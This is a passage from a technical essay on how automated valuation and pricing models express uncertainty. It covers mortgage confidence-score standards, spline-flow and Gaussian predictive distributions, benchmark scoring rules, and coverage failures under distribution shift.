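The American mortgage industry is now moving away from the FSD. In August 2025, its standards organization, MISMO, published the *Automated Valuation Model Common Confidence Score Standard and Guidance* (2025). Chrisman Commentary's *Turning Confidence into Clarity* (2026) explains that the score is the probability that the estimate is within 10% of the home's true market value, so a score of 85 means an 85% chance. In April 2026, MISMO (2026) gave the standard final status and named six companies that had implemented it. One of them, Veros, says the score is designed to replace the FSD, which many people found hard to interpret.

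The new score has an advantage for deferral because a lender can check it by counting sales, without assuming a shape for the error distribution. Of the homes with scores around 85, about 85% should sell within 10% of the estimate. The quality of the score still depends on how each vendor calculates it. If a vendor uses the normal curve to convert an FSD of 10%, the score is 68, but the true figure would be 82 if the errors followed the t distribution. Veros warns users to verify that a vendor's scores meet the definition before relying on them.

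However, the score doesn't measure how large the other errors are. Two homes can both have a score of 85, one with Gaussian errors and the other with errors from the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The chance that the value is more than 30% below the estimate is about 1 in 130,000 for the first and 1 in 190 for the second. An investor who bought only loans above a certain score, as Chrisman Commentary suggests investors could, would treat loans on these two homes alike.

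The score also counts undervaluations and overvaluations equally, although only overvaluations put the lender at risk. Cagan's older application has a better measure for this purpose, the "right-tail" confidence score, which is the chance that the estimate is no more than 10% too high. Cagan divides 10% by the home's FSD and looks up the result in a table of past errors instead of using the normal curve. In his illustration, an FSD of 10.27% gives a score of 88, whereas the normal curve would give 83.

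Scoring by a fixed margin can favour a worse estimate. For the car with possible hidden damage, an estimate of 17,600 euros is never within 10% of the true value, so it would score 0, while an estimate of 20,000 would score 80. A vendor competing on scores therefore has a reason to report the most likely value and leave out the 20% chance of damage, which is what a lender most needs to know.

In other uses, the 10% margin matters little to the decision. In Wales, the Valuation Office Agency's *Automated Valuation Model* helps value 1.5 million homes for a Council Tax revaluation in 2028. It puts homes into tax bands, scores the reliability of its estimates from the errors on comparable sales, and prioritizes batches of homes for manual review. The error that matters here is putting a home in the wrong band, so a fairly precise estimate close to a band boundary may need review more than a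 very uncertain one in the middle of a wide band.

### What American regulators require

Since 1 October 2025, a federal rule has required mortgage lenders and companies that package mortgages into securities to have quality controls for automated valuations. The rule covers decisions to grant or change a loan, and decisions to waive an appraisal. According to its text, the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), the controls must aim to

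- ensure "a high level of confidence in the estimates produced",
- guard against manipulated data,
- keep out conflicts of interest as far as possible,
- have random samples of the valuations tested and reviewed, and
- obey anti-discrimination law.

The rule doesn't define "a high level of confidence" numerically or specify which errors testing should cover. One of the roughly 50 commenters on the draft asked for standardized confidence scores, and another wanted set standards for testing and validation. The six agencies that issued the rule declined, arguing that lenders differ in size and risk, that detailed requirements would raise costs, and that the technology changes too quickly. They said a standards organization or independent testers could help lenders comply, and MISMO (2025) presents its score as support for the rule.

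The agencies' argument is reasonable, because a compulsory 68% test would have made lenders use a rather poor check. But the flexibility means that none of the five standards specifically requires a lender to look at the tails. To check them, a lender has to count the large overvaluations separately, such as homes that sold for at least 30% less than the estimate, and compare the count with the number the model predicted.

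### Which failures a repair can fix

A developer can fix some of these failures with simple repairs to the Gaussian head, but others require a different model.

| Repair | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the logarithm of the price | Negative prices, and errors that grow in proportion to the price | Heavy tails in percentage errors, separate peaks |
| Multiplying all standard deviations by one constant | Spreads that are all too narrow or too wide by the same factor | The shape, and the order in which cases go to review |
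| Conformal adjustment | The share of true values inside the intervals | The size of the misses, separate peaks |
| A table of past errors in standard deviations | Heavy tails or skew that all cases share | Shapes that differ from case to case |

A model that predicts a Gaussian for the logarithm of the price gives no probability to negative prices. This fixes the problem completely for the old car, because its prices are lognormal. However, converting the average logarithm back to euros gives the median price, about 2,300 euros for this car, rather than the mean of 3,000.

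A Gaussian on the logarithm of price is sometimes nearly adequate for real prices. *The Information Content of Taster's Valuation in Tea Auctions of India* (2020) fitted a model to the logarithms of tea prices. Based on the standard error, 95% of predictions should have been between 71% and 141% of the true price. The observed range was very close, at 74% to 146%, though a check at 95% can't reveal much about the tails.

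Taking logarithms of art prices doesn't automatically produce a bell-shaped distribution of errors. *Deep Learning for Art Market Valuation* (2025) examined the difference between the logarithm of the sale price and that of the middle of the auction house's estimate. Most differences were close to zero, but the tails were heavy and some works sold for far more than expected. These were human experts' errors pooled across many different works, so a model's errors for a single work might be distributed differently.

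Fitting the Gaussian to the logarithm of the value helps with the two houses. It gives a 21% chance that the house with possible subsidence is worth less than the loan, and a 12% chance for the house with the possible extension. The true chances are 20% and 0%, so the lender would at least appraise the right house. For the car with possible damage, the fitted curve is centred at about 16,650 euros, which is another price the car never sells for.

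Jordahn and colleagues multiplied every standard deviation by the same number to correct variances that had shrunk towards zero. This works well for that problem, but it can make the uncertainty estimates worse when errors have heavy tails. Suppose a vendor with a forecast standard deviation (FSD) of 10% finds that 82% of prices fall within one FSD and decides that the FSD is too large. To get the 68% expected under a normal distribution, it has to reduce the FSD to 6.9%. Only 90% of prices then fall within two FSDs, instead of 95%, and a shortfall of more than three FSDs is about 14 times as likely as under a normal distribution.

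Conformal methods set the width of an interval from errors on held-out cases. In a common version, the developer divides the absolute error on each held-out case by the standard deviation predicted for that case, then sorts the results. With 99 held-out cars and a target of 90%, each new interval extends the predicted standard deviation times the 90th smallest result to either side of the estimate. On average, at least 90% of new prices will then fall inside their intervals, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the new cars resemble the held-out ones.

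The guarantee is valuable, especially for models that have no intervals of their own. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (2023) notes that the tree-based models common in house valuation usually have none. But the guarantee covers only how often the price falls outside the interval, not by how much. With the t distribution, the multiplier for a 90% interval would be about 1.36, less than the Gaussian's 1.645, so the adjustment would narrow the intervals of a model with heavy-tailed errors.

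It wouldn't help much with separate peaks either. For a large number of cars like the one with possible damage, the 90% interval would run from 8,000 to 27,200 euros. It would contain both possible prices, along with thousands of others that never occur, and it wouldn't show the dealer that the car should be checked for damage. Since every interval is the same multiple of the standard deviation, a dealer who defers the cars with the widest intervals would defer the same cars as before.

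Cagan's table replaces the normal curve with the observed distribution of past errors, measured in standard deviations. This is the best of the four repairs for a lender, because it gives the chance of a loss of any size on either side. If all hatchback prices follow the same t distribution, a large enough table will show a 1 in 144 chance of losing more than 3,000 euros, and the dealer will send the cars to an expert.

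The table gives wrong risks when the shape of the error distribution differs from case to case. If a list has equal numbers of the two kinds of house, their combined errors form a symmetric distribution, and 10% of the houses are worth less than the loan. The table therefore gives both kinds a 10% risk, although the true risks are 0% and 20%. Both kinds have the same predicted mean and variance, so no adjustment that uses only those two numbers can assign them different risks.

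A developer can make a separate table for each type of home if the inputs distinguish them, for example by soil type. Spatially weighted conformal prediction similarly gives more weight to nearby held-out homes. But each table then relies on fewer sales. With 1,000 held-out homes and errors from the t distribution, only about seven homes would fall short by more than three standard deviations. Splitting the 1,000 homes into ten equal groups leaves less than one such home per group on average, which is far too few to estimate the risk.

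## Models that predict other shapes, and what they gain

To distinguish the risk for the house with possible subsidence from the risk for the house with the possible extension, a model must be able to predict a differently shaped distribution for each. Several kinds of model can do this, and they fit some datasets much better than a Gaussian does. It is less clear whether they are also better at choosing cases for human review.

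### Four ways to represent a distribution

The car that is worth 20,000 euros, or 8,000 with hidden damage, shows how the main families differ. The chance of damage is 20%.

| Family | What the model outputs | Output for this car |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | Prices at fixed probability levels | 8,000 at every level below 20%, 20,000 at every level above |
| Mixture of Gaussians | Weights, centres and spreads of several bell curves | Weight 0.2 near 8,000, weight 0.8 near 20,000 |
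| Bins | A probability for each price range | 20% in the bin around 8,000, 80% in the bin around 20,000 |
| Spline flow | A curve that turns a standard normal variable into a price | A curve that jumps from about 8,000 to about 20,000 |

**Quantile regression** uses the pinball loss. For a quantile at level α, each euro by which the price exceeds the prediction adds α to the loss, and each euro by which it falls short adds 1 − α. At a level of 25%, overestimating by a euro adds three times as much loss as underestimating by a euro, which matches the costs of the dealer who had to quote a guaranteed price. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels, so training on many evenly spaced quantiles, as was done for TabICLv2, comes close to minimizing the CRPS.

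Separately predicted quantiles can contradict each other, for example when the 20% quantile is higher than the 25% quantile. *TABRELIBENCH* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 199 levels from 0.5% to 99.5% and repairs such crossings by replacing each quantile with the highest value predicted at or below its level. The grid has no information beyond its ends, so a dealer who wants to keep the chance of a large loss below 1 in 200 would be relying on its outermost quantile.

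**A mixture of Gaussians** adds up several bell curves, each with its own weight, mean and standard deviation. Two are enough for the car with possible damage, but Madhusudhanan and colleagues note that complex distributions typically need many. Training also needs a safeguard, because if one curve is centred exactly on a training price and its standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the density at that price grows without limit. The log score then keeps improving even though the model has learned nothing useful about other cars.

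**Bins** turn regression into classification. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, explains that the network gives each bin a raw score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The density is uniform within each bin, so if the bin from 19,900 to 20,100 euros has a probability of 6%, the density there is 0.06/200, or 0.0003 per euro. The bins are narrow near typical values and wide in the tails. Prior Labs set the bin borders from synthetic data before pretraining, and the software only rescales them to the mean and standard deviation of the user's prices.

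TabPFN returns only the mean of this distribution unless the user asks for more. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) show how much the mean can miss, using synthetic data with two separate bands of outcomes. TabPFN's distribution followed both bands closely, while the mean fell in the empty space between them.

### How TabResFlow builds a spline flow

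A normalizing flow starts with a variable z that follows a standard normal distribution and passes it through a rising curve f to get a price. If f is the straight line 20,000 + 1,000z, the result is the hatchback's Gaussian. Bending the line changes the shape of the distribution. Steep parts of the curve spread probability over many prices, and nearly flat parts concentrate it on a few. For the car with possible damage, the curve stays near 8,000 until z reaches −0.84, then climbs steeply to 20,000. Since z is below −0.84 with probability 20%, the price is near 8,000 with that probability.

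TabResFlow, the model that Madhusudhanan and colleagues tested on used cars, predicts a separate curve for each case:

1. A small neural network turns each numerical input, such as mileage, into a list of numbers. A lookup table that the model learns in training does the same for each category, such as the brand.
2. The model joins these lists together and passes them through a series of residual blocks. Each block computes a correction and adds it to what it received. This design is known as a ResNet.
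3. From the result, the network computes the positions of several points on the curve, called knots, and the slope of the curve at each. Both coordinates of the knots increase and all the slopes are positive, so the curve always rises.
4. A formula fills in the curve between the knots.

Take two neighbouring knots at (z₀, y₀) and (z₁, y₁), with slopes d₀ and d₁. Let s be the slope of the straight line between them and let t be the share of the way from z₀ to z₁. The curve is then

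f(z) = y₀ + (y₁ − y₀) · [s t² + d₀ t(1 − t)] / [s + (d₀ + d₁ − 2s) t(1 − t)].

This is a ratio of two quadratics, so the software can invert it exactly by solving a quadratic equation. Given a price y, it finds the matching z and computes the density with the change-of-variables formula:

p(y) = φ(z) / f′(z),

where φ is the standard normal density and f′(z) is the slope of the curve. Suppose one pair of knots is at (0, 20,000) and (1, 22,000), with slopes of 1,000 and 4,000.

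| z | Price | Share of cars selling for less | Slope | Density per 1,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | 20,667 | 69% | 1,778 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 22,000 | 84% | 4,000 | 0.060 |

The growing slope stretches the upper half of the distribution into a long tail of high prices for this car. Training adjusts the whole network to minimize the average log score, −ln φ(z) + ln f′(z). A sale at 20,667 euros would score 8.53.

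The flow gives any quantile directly. The median, for instance, is the price at z = 0. The mean has no simple formula, so Madhusudhanan and colleagues average 1,000 random draws. For a car whose predicted price has a standard deviation of 4,000 euros, this sampling adds a random error of about 126 euros to the estimated mean.

Two earlier flow models for tables, TreeFlow and NodeFlow, must solve differential equations to make a prediction. TabResFlow was about 5.6 times as fast as NodeFlow on average. A Gaussian head is far faster than either TabResFlow or NodeFlow, taking between 0.02 and 0.06 seconds on four datasets, compared with 3 to 33 seconds for TabResFlow.

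### Log scores and CRPS on public data

Madhusudhanan and colleagues compared TabResFlow with six other models on nine public datasets. TabResFlow had the best log score on four of them and the best average rank, 2.22, ahead of TreeFlow's 3.11 and NodeFlow's 3.67. They also describe the result as a 9.64% improvement over TreeFlow, but that percentage has no clear meaning because it depends on the units of the target.

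They report the CRPS as well for some of the models. On seven of the datasets, this allows a comparison with CatBoost, a widely used model built from decision trees:

| Dataset | Log score, CatBoost | Log score, TabResFlow | CRPS, CatBoost | CRPS, TabResFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 3.06 | 2.90 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Energy | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −0.63 | −1.29 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
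| Power plant | 2.72 | 2.60 | 1.68 | 1.96 |
| Protein | 2.73 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1.78 |
| Wine | 0.93 | −0.85 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Yacht | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

TabResFlow wins on six of the seven datasets by log score but on only two by CRPS. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between test splits, and the CatBoost log scores come from earlier papers, so CatBoost's log scores and CRPS may come from differently tuned models. Still, someone who saw only the CRPS results would probably choose CatBoost.

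The Protein dataset provides the best evidence that shape matters. TabResFlow's point estimates were less accurate there than CatBoost's, with a root mean squared error of 4.44 against 3.92, but its CRPS was 6% lower. That improvement must therefore come from better predictive distributions.

### A Gaussian baseline that probably failed

To find out what the spline contributes, Madhusudhanan and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian head and kept the rest of the network unchanged. This is a much better test of the distribution's shape than a comparison with CatBoost, provided the Gaussian version trains properly. The next table gives the log scores and those of an ensemble of Gaussian networks.

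| Dataset | Same network with a Gaussian head | TabResFlow | Ensemble of Gaussian networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 3.07 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.15 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm | 0.76 | −1.29 | −1.20 |
| Naval | 0.74 | −5.30 | −5.63 |

The Gaussian ensemble's scores show that the bell shape did not cause the large gaps on Kin8nm and Naval. NGBoost, a tree-based model that also assumes a fixed shape, scored −5.34 on Naval. Madhusudhanan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that flexible distributions have a "critical role".

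The size of the two bad scores suggests that the variance output was stuck. All seven models in the main comparison had a root mean squared error on Naval that rounds to 0.00. If the network with the Gaussian head was about as accurate, its log score of 0.74 means it predicted a standard deviation of about 0.83, more than 160 times a typical error. Both scores also varied by less than 0.005 across 20 test splits, while TabResFlow's varied by 0.11 on Naval.

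The Naval and Kin8nm results may come from a raw variance output that never moved from zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues keep the variance positive with the formula ln(1 + eᵃ), which gives 0.693 when the raw output a is zero. A Gaussian with that variance and negligible errors has a log score of 0.74, the Naval result. With typical errors of 0.18, close to those of the weaker models on Kin8nm, its score is 0.76, the Kin8nm result. These matches could be a coincidence.

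The remaining datasets are Concrete and Energy. The difference on Concrete is smaller than the variation between splits. On Energy it is larger, but NGBoost did better than TabResFlow there, at 0.60. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the Gaussian shape limited the network's performance.

### Targets that are whole numbers

TabResFlow's most impressive log score, −0.85 on Wine against 0.93 for CatBoost, has a different problem because the target is a quality grade, which is always a whole number. The log score uses a density, and a model can raise that density without limit by putting its probability into ever narrower spikes at the possible grades.

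Suppose a model gives the correct grade a probability of 60% and spreads it evenly over an interval around that grade.

| Width of the interval | Density at the grade | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 6 | −1.79 |
| 0.01 | 60 | −4.09 |
| 0.001 | 600 | −6.40 |

Every row describes the same belief about the wine. Each tenfold reduction in the width of the spikes improves the score by 2.3, without limit. Making them about six times as narrow would be enough to account for the whole gap between CatBoost and TabResFlow.

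The CRPS doesn't use a density, so it doesn't have this loophole. CatBoost, NodeFlow and TabResFlow all had a CRPS of 0.34. TabResFlow had a much lower root mean squared error on Wine than CatBoost, 0.39 against 0.63, so it may have learned something real about the grades, but in that case its CRPS should have been better too.

Madhusudhanan and colleagues explain the Wine result by saying that models with a fixed shape struggle when a distribution has several peaks. The peaks are real, but they occur because wine grades are whole numbers. A developer could avoid the problem by predicting a probability for each grade and taking the logarithm of that probability rather than of a density.

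In *ScoringBench*, Landsgesell and colleagues note that the log score is strictly proper only for continuous distributions. They smooth out spikes in a model's output before computing scores that depend on a density. They also exclude targets with fewer than four distinct values, but this still leaves in a wine-quality dataset. Car prices may need similar care, because sellers often choose prices such as 9,990 euros.

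### The used-car experiment

The used-car test is much larger, with 2,239,473 records from online marketplaces such as AutoScout24 and mobile.de, covering February 2022 to February 2024. Each record has 64 features, including mileage, damage history and how long the car was on offer. One of the five researchers works at Volkswagen Financial Services, and all five belong to a research centre with the company's initials in its name. The company has a commercial interest in pricing used cars, but the researchers have published their code.

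Madhusudhanan and colleagues split the data by date, so the models had to predict later sales from earlier ones, as a dealer would. For the February 2024 test, they trained the models on about 2.06 million earlier sales, tuned them on the next four weeks, and tested them on the 98,624 sales of the last four weeks. They repeated this with test periods ending in January 2024 and December 2023.

To simulate deferral, they ranked the cars by predicted standard deviation and computed the AURC from the average percentage error at automation rates from 10% to 100%. The most informative comparison is again with the same type of network using a Gaussian head, which worked properly this time. Lower is better in every column.

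| Test period and model | AURC | Average percentage error, no deferral | AURC ÷ average error | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, Gaussian head | 4.88 | 7.26 | 0.67 | 8.25 | 1,429 |
| February 2024, TabResFlow | 4.54 | 6.85 | 0.66 | 9.03 | 1,395 |
| January 2024, Gaussian head | 5.31 | 7.66 | 0.69 | 8.34 | 1,535 |
| January 2024, TabResFlow | 4.73 | 7.06 | 0.67 | 9.08 | 1,433 |
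| December 2023, Gaussian head | 4.98 | 7.40 | 0.67 | 8.72 | 1,565 |
| December 2023, TabResFlow | 4.90 | 7.32 | 0.67 | 9.16 | 1,631 |

TabResFlow had the lower AURC in all three periods. Madhusudhanan and colleagues attribute this to its flexible distribution.

### Did the shape improve deferral?

More accurate prices alone lower the AURC, but dividing it by the average error removes most of this effect. Because the area starts at an automation rate of 10%, a random ranking would give a ratio of 0.90. Both models' ratios are well below that, so their standard deviations identify many of the difficult cars, but the two ratios are almost the same.

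In February 2024, TabResFlow's AURC was 0.34 lower than the Gaussian network's. Its greater accuracy alone would have lowered the AURC by about 0.28 if it had ranked the cars only as well as the Gaussian network did. That leaves 0.06 for better ranking, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. Better ranking accounts for 0.16 of the 0.58 difference in January and 0.03 of the 0.08 difference in December. Greater accuracy explains between two thirds and four fifths of the improvement in each period.

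Madhusudhanan and colleagues cite the December results as support, because TabResFlow had a lower AURC than NGBoost (4.90 against 5.03) despite a slightly higher average error. This shows that TabResFlow ranked its estimates better than NGBoost did. But the Gaussian network also had a lower AURC than NGBoost that month, at 4.98, and its average error was even higher than TabResFlow's. Something about the neural networks seems to help with ranking, even without the spline.

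Training with a flexible distribution may have made the prices more accurate, and more accurate prices are valuable to a dealer whatever the cause. But accuracy can also be improved in other ways. ProbSAINT, a larger network with a Gaussian head, had an average error of 6.92% and an AURC of 4.69 in February, much closer to TabResFlow's results than to those of the smaller Gaussian network.

TabResFlow is trained to minimize the log score, but its log score on new cars was worse than the Gaussian network's in every period. The February gap of 0.78 means that the geometric mean of the density it assigned to the actual prices was less than half the Gaussian network's. Its CRPS was better in two periods and worse in the third. If the flexible shape had captured the real distribution of car prices, both scores should have improved. A few sales at prices where the model put almost no probability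 could cause a gap like this in the log score.

TabResFlow's root mean squared error was also higher than the Gaussian network's in all three periods, for example 3,489 against 3,367 in February. TabResFlow was more accurate in percentage terms but probably made larger errors on some expensive cars. The Gaussian network might therefore have been better for a dealer who counts losses in euros.

The experiment also ranks cars by standard deviation but measures errors as percentages, so it tends to automate cheap cars first. Ranking by standard deviation divided by estimated price would have suited the percentage error better and might have lowered both models' AURC.

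Most importantly, the standard deviation was the only part of the predictive distribution that affected which cars the system deferred. Skew, separate peaks and heavy tails mattered only through their effect on that number, so the experiment couldn't show the main benefit of a flexible shape, if there was one. A better test would defer cars by the chance of losing more than a set amount. This is easy to compute with a spline flow, because it is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the z that corresponds to the lowest acceptable price.

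Madhusudhanan and colleagues tried entropy of the predicted density, which is the expected log score, as a second uncertainty score on eight public datasets. They measured error on the automated cases with the root mean squared error. Ranking by standard deviation gave a lower AURC than ranking by entropy on all eight, for both TabResFlow and NodeFlow. On Concrete, for example, TabResFlow's AURC was 3.63 with the standard deviation and 4.04 with entropy. This result follows from the theory of deferral, because the variance is the lowest expected loss under squared error. These tests, like the used-car experiment, therefore measure little beyond how well a model estimates the spread.

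A better log score did not always mean better deferral. On Energy, TabResFlow had a better log score than NodeFlow (0.77 against 0.90), but its AURC was almost four times as high (1.61 against 0.42). Poor point estimates on a few test splits probably caused much of the difference in AURC.

### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

Since 2025, the strongest competitors on small and medium-sized tables have been tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICLv2. Their developers pretrain them on many tables, often synthetic ones. To price a car, the model takes the dealer's past sales as part of its input and predicts the price without further training. Many of these models output bins or quantiles.

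*ScoringBench* gives such models at most 2,400 training cases per dataset. In the results of 8 September 2026, ExaOneTabular and TabPFNv3 had the best average ranks by CRPS, 8.72 and 8.73 among about 50 models. NGBoost with a Gaussian averaged 39.8, and a neural network that predicts a mixture of Gaussians, a more flexible shape, did no better at 41.3. Pretraining seems to matter more than the choice of shape, but the benchmark doesn't include a foundation model with a Gaussian head, which would separate the two effects.

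One comparison comes a little closer to isolating the effect of shape. Landsgesell and colleagues also used a conformal method to build new distributions around TabICLv2's predictions from past errors. The model's average rank by CRPS worsened from 14.1 to 32.0. The original distributions were evidently better, although even this difference is negligible by the benchmark's measure of effect size. The replacements may also have lost information about which cases have a wide spread, so shape may not explain the whole difference.

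TabReliBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, covers 81 regression datasets with up to 5,000 training cases each. A different model came first on each type of measure:

| Measure | Best average rank |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of point estimates (R²) | LimiX-2 |
| CRPS | TabPFNv3.5 |
| Calibration | Causilo |

In this benchmark, LimiX-2 is the most accurate model but provides no predictive distribution for regression, so a dealer who chose it would get no uncertainty score.

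Both benchmarks therefore find that rankings depend on the score. In an example from Landsgesell and colleagues, one forecaster is always off by 0.1, while another is exactly right except on about 7% of cases, where it is off by 2. The second ranks first under a score that barely distinguishes large errors from small ones, but fourth out of five under squared error. A dealer's choice between two such models depends on whether the dealer can afford an occasional large loss.

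Landsgesell and colleagues gave TabPFN additional training on a range of scores and found that the model trained on a given score was often not the best by that score. They leave open why this happens. One version, trained on a score that is more tolerant of large errors than the CRPS, ranked among the best across a whole family of scores. They suggest tuning the choice of training score like any other setting.

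The changes in ranking are easy to exaggerate, because the differences in CRPS among the leading models in *ScoringBench* are mostly negligible in size. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the variation in CRPS came from the datasets, and that the foundation models tended to do well or badly on the same datasets. Developers will probably learn more by testing two or three good models on their own data than by studying a leaderboard.

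Zhao and colleagues also looked for groups of cases in which the intervals fail. They used half of the test cases to find the range or category of a single input where the 90% intervals contained the smallest share of true values, then measured coverage for that group in the other half. The foundation models' intervals contained close to 90% of true values overall, but every model did worse in its weakest group. The drop was small for TabPFNv3.5, TabICLv2 and Causilo. Conformal adjustments, including some designed to adapt to the inputs, didn't reliably remove the drop. Coverage errors were more closely related to the amount of training data, especially the number of cases per input, than to the accuracy of the point estimates, which was no guide to calibration.

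Neither benchmark measures deferral. *ScoringBench* reports how much a model's predicted standard deviations vary from case to case. They must vary for the model to rank cases, but a model could score highly on this measure by varying them at random. Both benchmarks also use far fewer training cases than the two million sales in the used-car experiment, so they can't show which kind of model a large dealer should choose.

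### Do better forecasts lead to better decisions?

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, December 2025) tested the step that these benchmarks leave out. It compared the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine learning model. Each system produced 50 possible versions of the weather up to 15 days ahead, for every day of 2021.

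The first decision was whether a farmer should protect a crop from frost. Raeth and Ludwig set a temperature at which the crop dies and treated the crop as safe 3 °C above it. Between those two temperatures, the cost of leaving the crop unprotected falls steadily from its maximum to zero, while the cost of unnecessary protection rises. The maximum cost is 10r for a lost crop and 10(1 − r) for unnecessary protection, where r is between 0 and 1. For each forecast, a simulated farmer averages the cost of each action over the 50 versions and chooses the action with the lower average.

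Suppose 10 of the 50 versions would kill the crop and 40 are safely warm. If r is 0.6, the expected cost is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for leaving the crop unprotected and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 for protecting it, so the farmer does nothing. If r is 0.9, the expected cost is 1.8 without protection and 0.8 with it, so the farmer protects the crop. A dealer makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether a 20% chance of hidden damage justifies an inspection.

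The two systems had a similar CRPS for temperatures 15 days ahead, so a farmer choosing by CRPS would have had no reason to prefer either one. But the machine learning model led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, and up to 11% higher for crops sensitive to mild cold.

This can happen because the CRPS adds up errors at all temperatures, whereas a farmer's decision depends on a narrow range. One system can be better around −4 °C and the other around 4 °C, and the differences cancel in the total. Raeth and Ludwig note that every proper scoring rule corresponds to the costs of some decision, so anyone who chooses the CRPS implicitly chooses a particular set of costs.

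Results from two other tasks fit this explanation. For warnings about extreme heat 10 days ahead, the machine learning model reduced costs by up to 9% at high temperature thresholds, although the CRPS was again similar. For wind farms deciding how much electricity to promise, the systems differed little in CRPS or cost. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is because such decisions depend on the whole range of wind speeds.

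The farmers and their costs were invented, and the largest differences come from the extremes of a grid of possible costs, so a typical user would see smaller ones. Raeth and Ludwig also checked each system against a different record of the actual weather, which could have affected the costs more at some temperatures than at others. Even so, the frost results show that two forecasts with nearly the same average score can lead to different decisions.

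A dealer could run the same kind of test on past sales. For each car, the software would use the predictive distribution to choose between buying immediately and paying 500 euros for an inspection first. The dealer would add up the inspection fees and the actual losses. By running the test with a Gaussian head and again with a spline on the same network, the dealer could measure in euros how much the flexible shape contributes, which the used-car experiment could not do.

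## Errors that the predicted spread does not show

A spline flow can give the two houses different risks, but it shares a weakness with the simplest Gaussian head, because both learn their predictive distributions from past cases. The model that overprices electric hatchbacks by 3,000 euros would still predict prices clustered around 20,000 euros if it used bins, quantiles or a spline instead of a Gaussian, because its training data contains only petrol car sales. With a standard deviation of 1,000 euros, the Gaussian puts the chance of a price below 17,000 euros at 0.13%, but about half of the electric cars sell for less than that.

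Better training on the same sales wouldn't help, because cars that nobody has sold yet don't contribute to the training loss. The predicted spread is an estimate, like the predicted price, and both can be wrong at once when the training data has few similar cars.

### How new cases come to differ from old ones

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of ten datasets for testing models on realistic distribution shifts. It distinguishes shifts that introduce entirely new groups of cases from shifts that change the proportions of familiar ones. A hospital that supplied no training data is a new group, and so are the electric hatchbacks.

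A change in the proportions of different kinds of car can make prediction intervals less reliable even if the model was trained on every kind. For example, the model that gives every car the same 90% interval covers practically all hatchback prices but only 80% of convertible prices. If convertibles go from half of the cars to 90%, coverage falls from 90% to 82%, although no car's price distribution has changed.

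The relation between inputs and prices can also change. If a new tax lowers all hatchback prices by 3,000 euros overnight, the model's inputs for the cars on the lot stay the same, so the change can't be detected from them until some of the cars sell.

### Interval coverage on shifted images

Gustafsson and colleagues showed in 2023 how badly intervals can fail under such shifts. They tested ten methods for estimating one number per image on 12 image datasets. Five methods give an interval for every image: constant-width conformal prediction, quantile regression, a Gaussian network, an ensemble of ordinary networks and an ensemble of Gaussian networks. The other five add a deferral rule to a Gaussian network or ensemble. Before testing, the researchers adjusted all the intervals to contain exactly 90% of the true values on held-out images that resembled the training images.

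| Quantity to estimate | Training images | Test images | Interval coverage of the five methods without deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells, no shift | 1 to 200 cells | 1 to 200 cells | Very close to 90% |
| Number of cells, shifted | 50 to 150 cells | 1 to 200 cells | Far below 90%; 59% for the Gaussian ensemble |
| Wealth of an area, from satellite images | Some African countries | Other African countries | 82% to 89% |
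| Volume of the heart's left ventricle | Contracted hearts | Filled hearts | 60% to 80% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Austria | Australia | 82% at best |
| Area covered by buildings | Two American cities | Rural Europe | 81% at best |

No method reached 90% interval coverage on any of the six real-world datasets. Gustafsson and colleagues also gradually narrowed the range of cell counts in the training images while keeping the full range in the test images, and coverage fell with each step.

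The conformal method has a mathematical guarantee, but it failed along with the others. The guarantee holds only if past and new cases are exchangeable, which means that every order of arrival is equally likely. A filled heart arriving after thousands of contracted ones violates this. Gustafsson and colleagues warn that guarantees of this kind can create "a false sense of security" when users don't check the assumption.

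These were small networks working on 64-by-64-pixel images, so the percentages are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. The failures have a more general cause, which is that the held-out images used for the adjustment contained no trace of the shift.

### Deferring unfamiliar inputs

Gustafsson and colleagues then let the Gaussian network defer some images, setting each threshold to defer 5% of the held-out images. Deferring the images with the highest predicted variance barely improved interval coverage. This makes sense, because the network never had to learn a variance for images with 180 cells.

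Another approach compares new images with the training images, without using the network's prediction. The network turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, called features, before it makes its estimate. Gustafsson and colleagues fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the features of the training images and deferred new images whose features had low density under it. They also tried the average distance to the ten most similar training images, which worked less well.

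| | Interval coverage, no deferral | Interval coverage, unfamiliar images deferred | Share of images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells, shifted | 54% | 89% | 54% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 75% | 71% |

On the cell images, the method kept about half of the test set. This is close to what a user would want, since about half of the images have between 50 and 150 cells if the counts are spread evenly.

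On the heart images, it deferred 29% of the cases for almost no benefit. Only 27% of the intervals missed the true value, so deferring the right 29% could have removed every miss. The percentages imply that about 68% of the intervals for the deferred hearts were correct, compared with 75% for those it kept, so how unusual an image looked had little to do with whether the estimate was wrong.

The other real-world datasets gave similarly small improvements. Gustafsson and colleagues don't know why the method worked on synthetic images and not on real ones, but suggest that four Gaussians may be too simple a description of real images. Another possible reason is that real images differ in many ways that don't affect the estimate, such as scanner settings.

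### Twelve methods on engineering data

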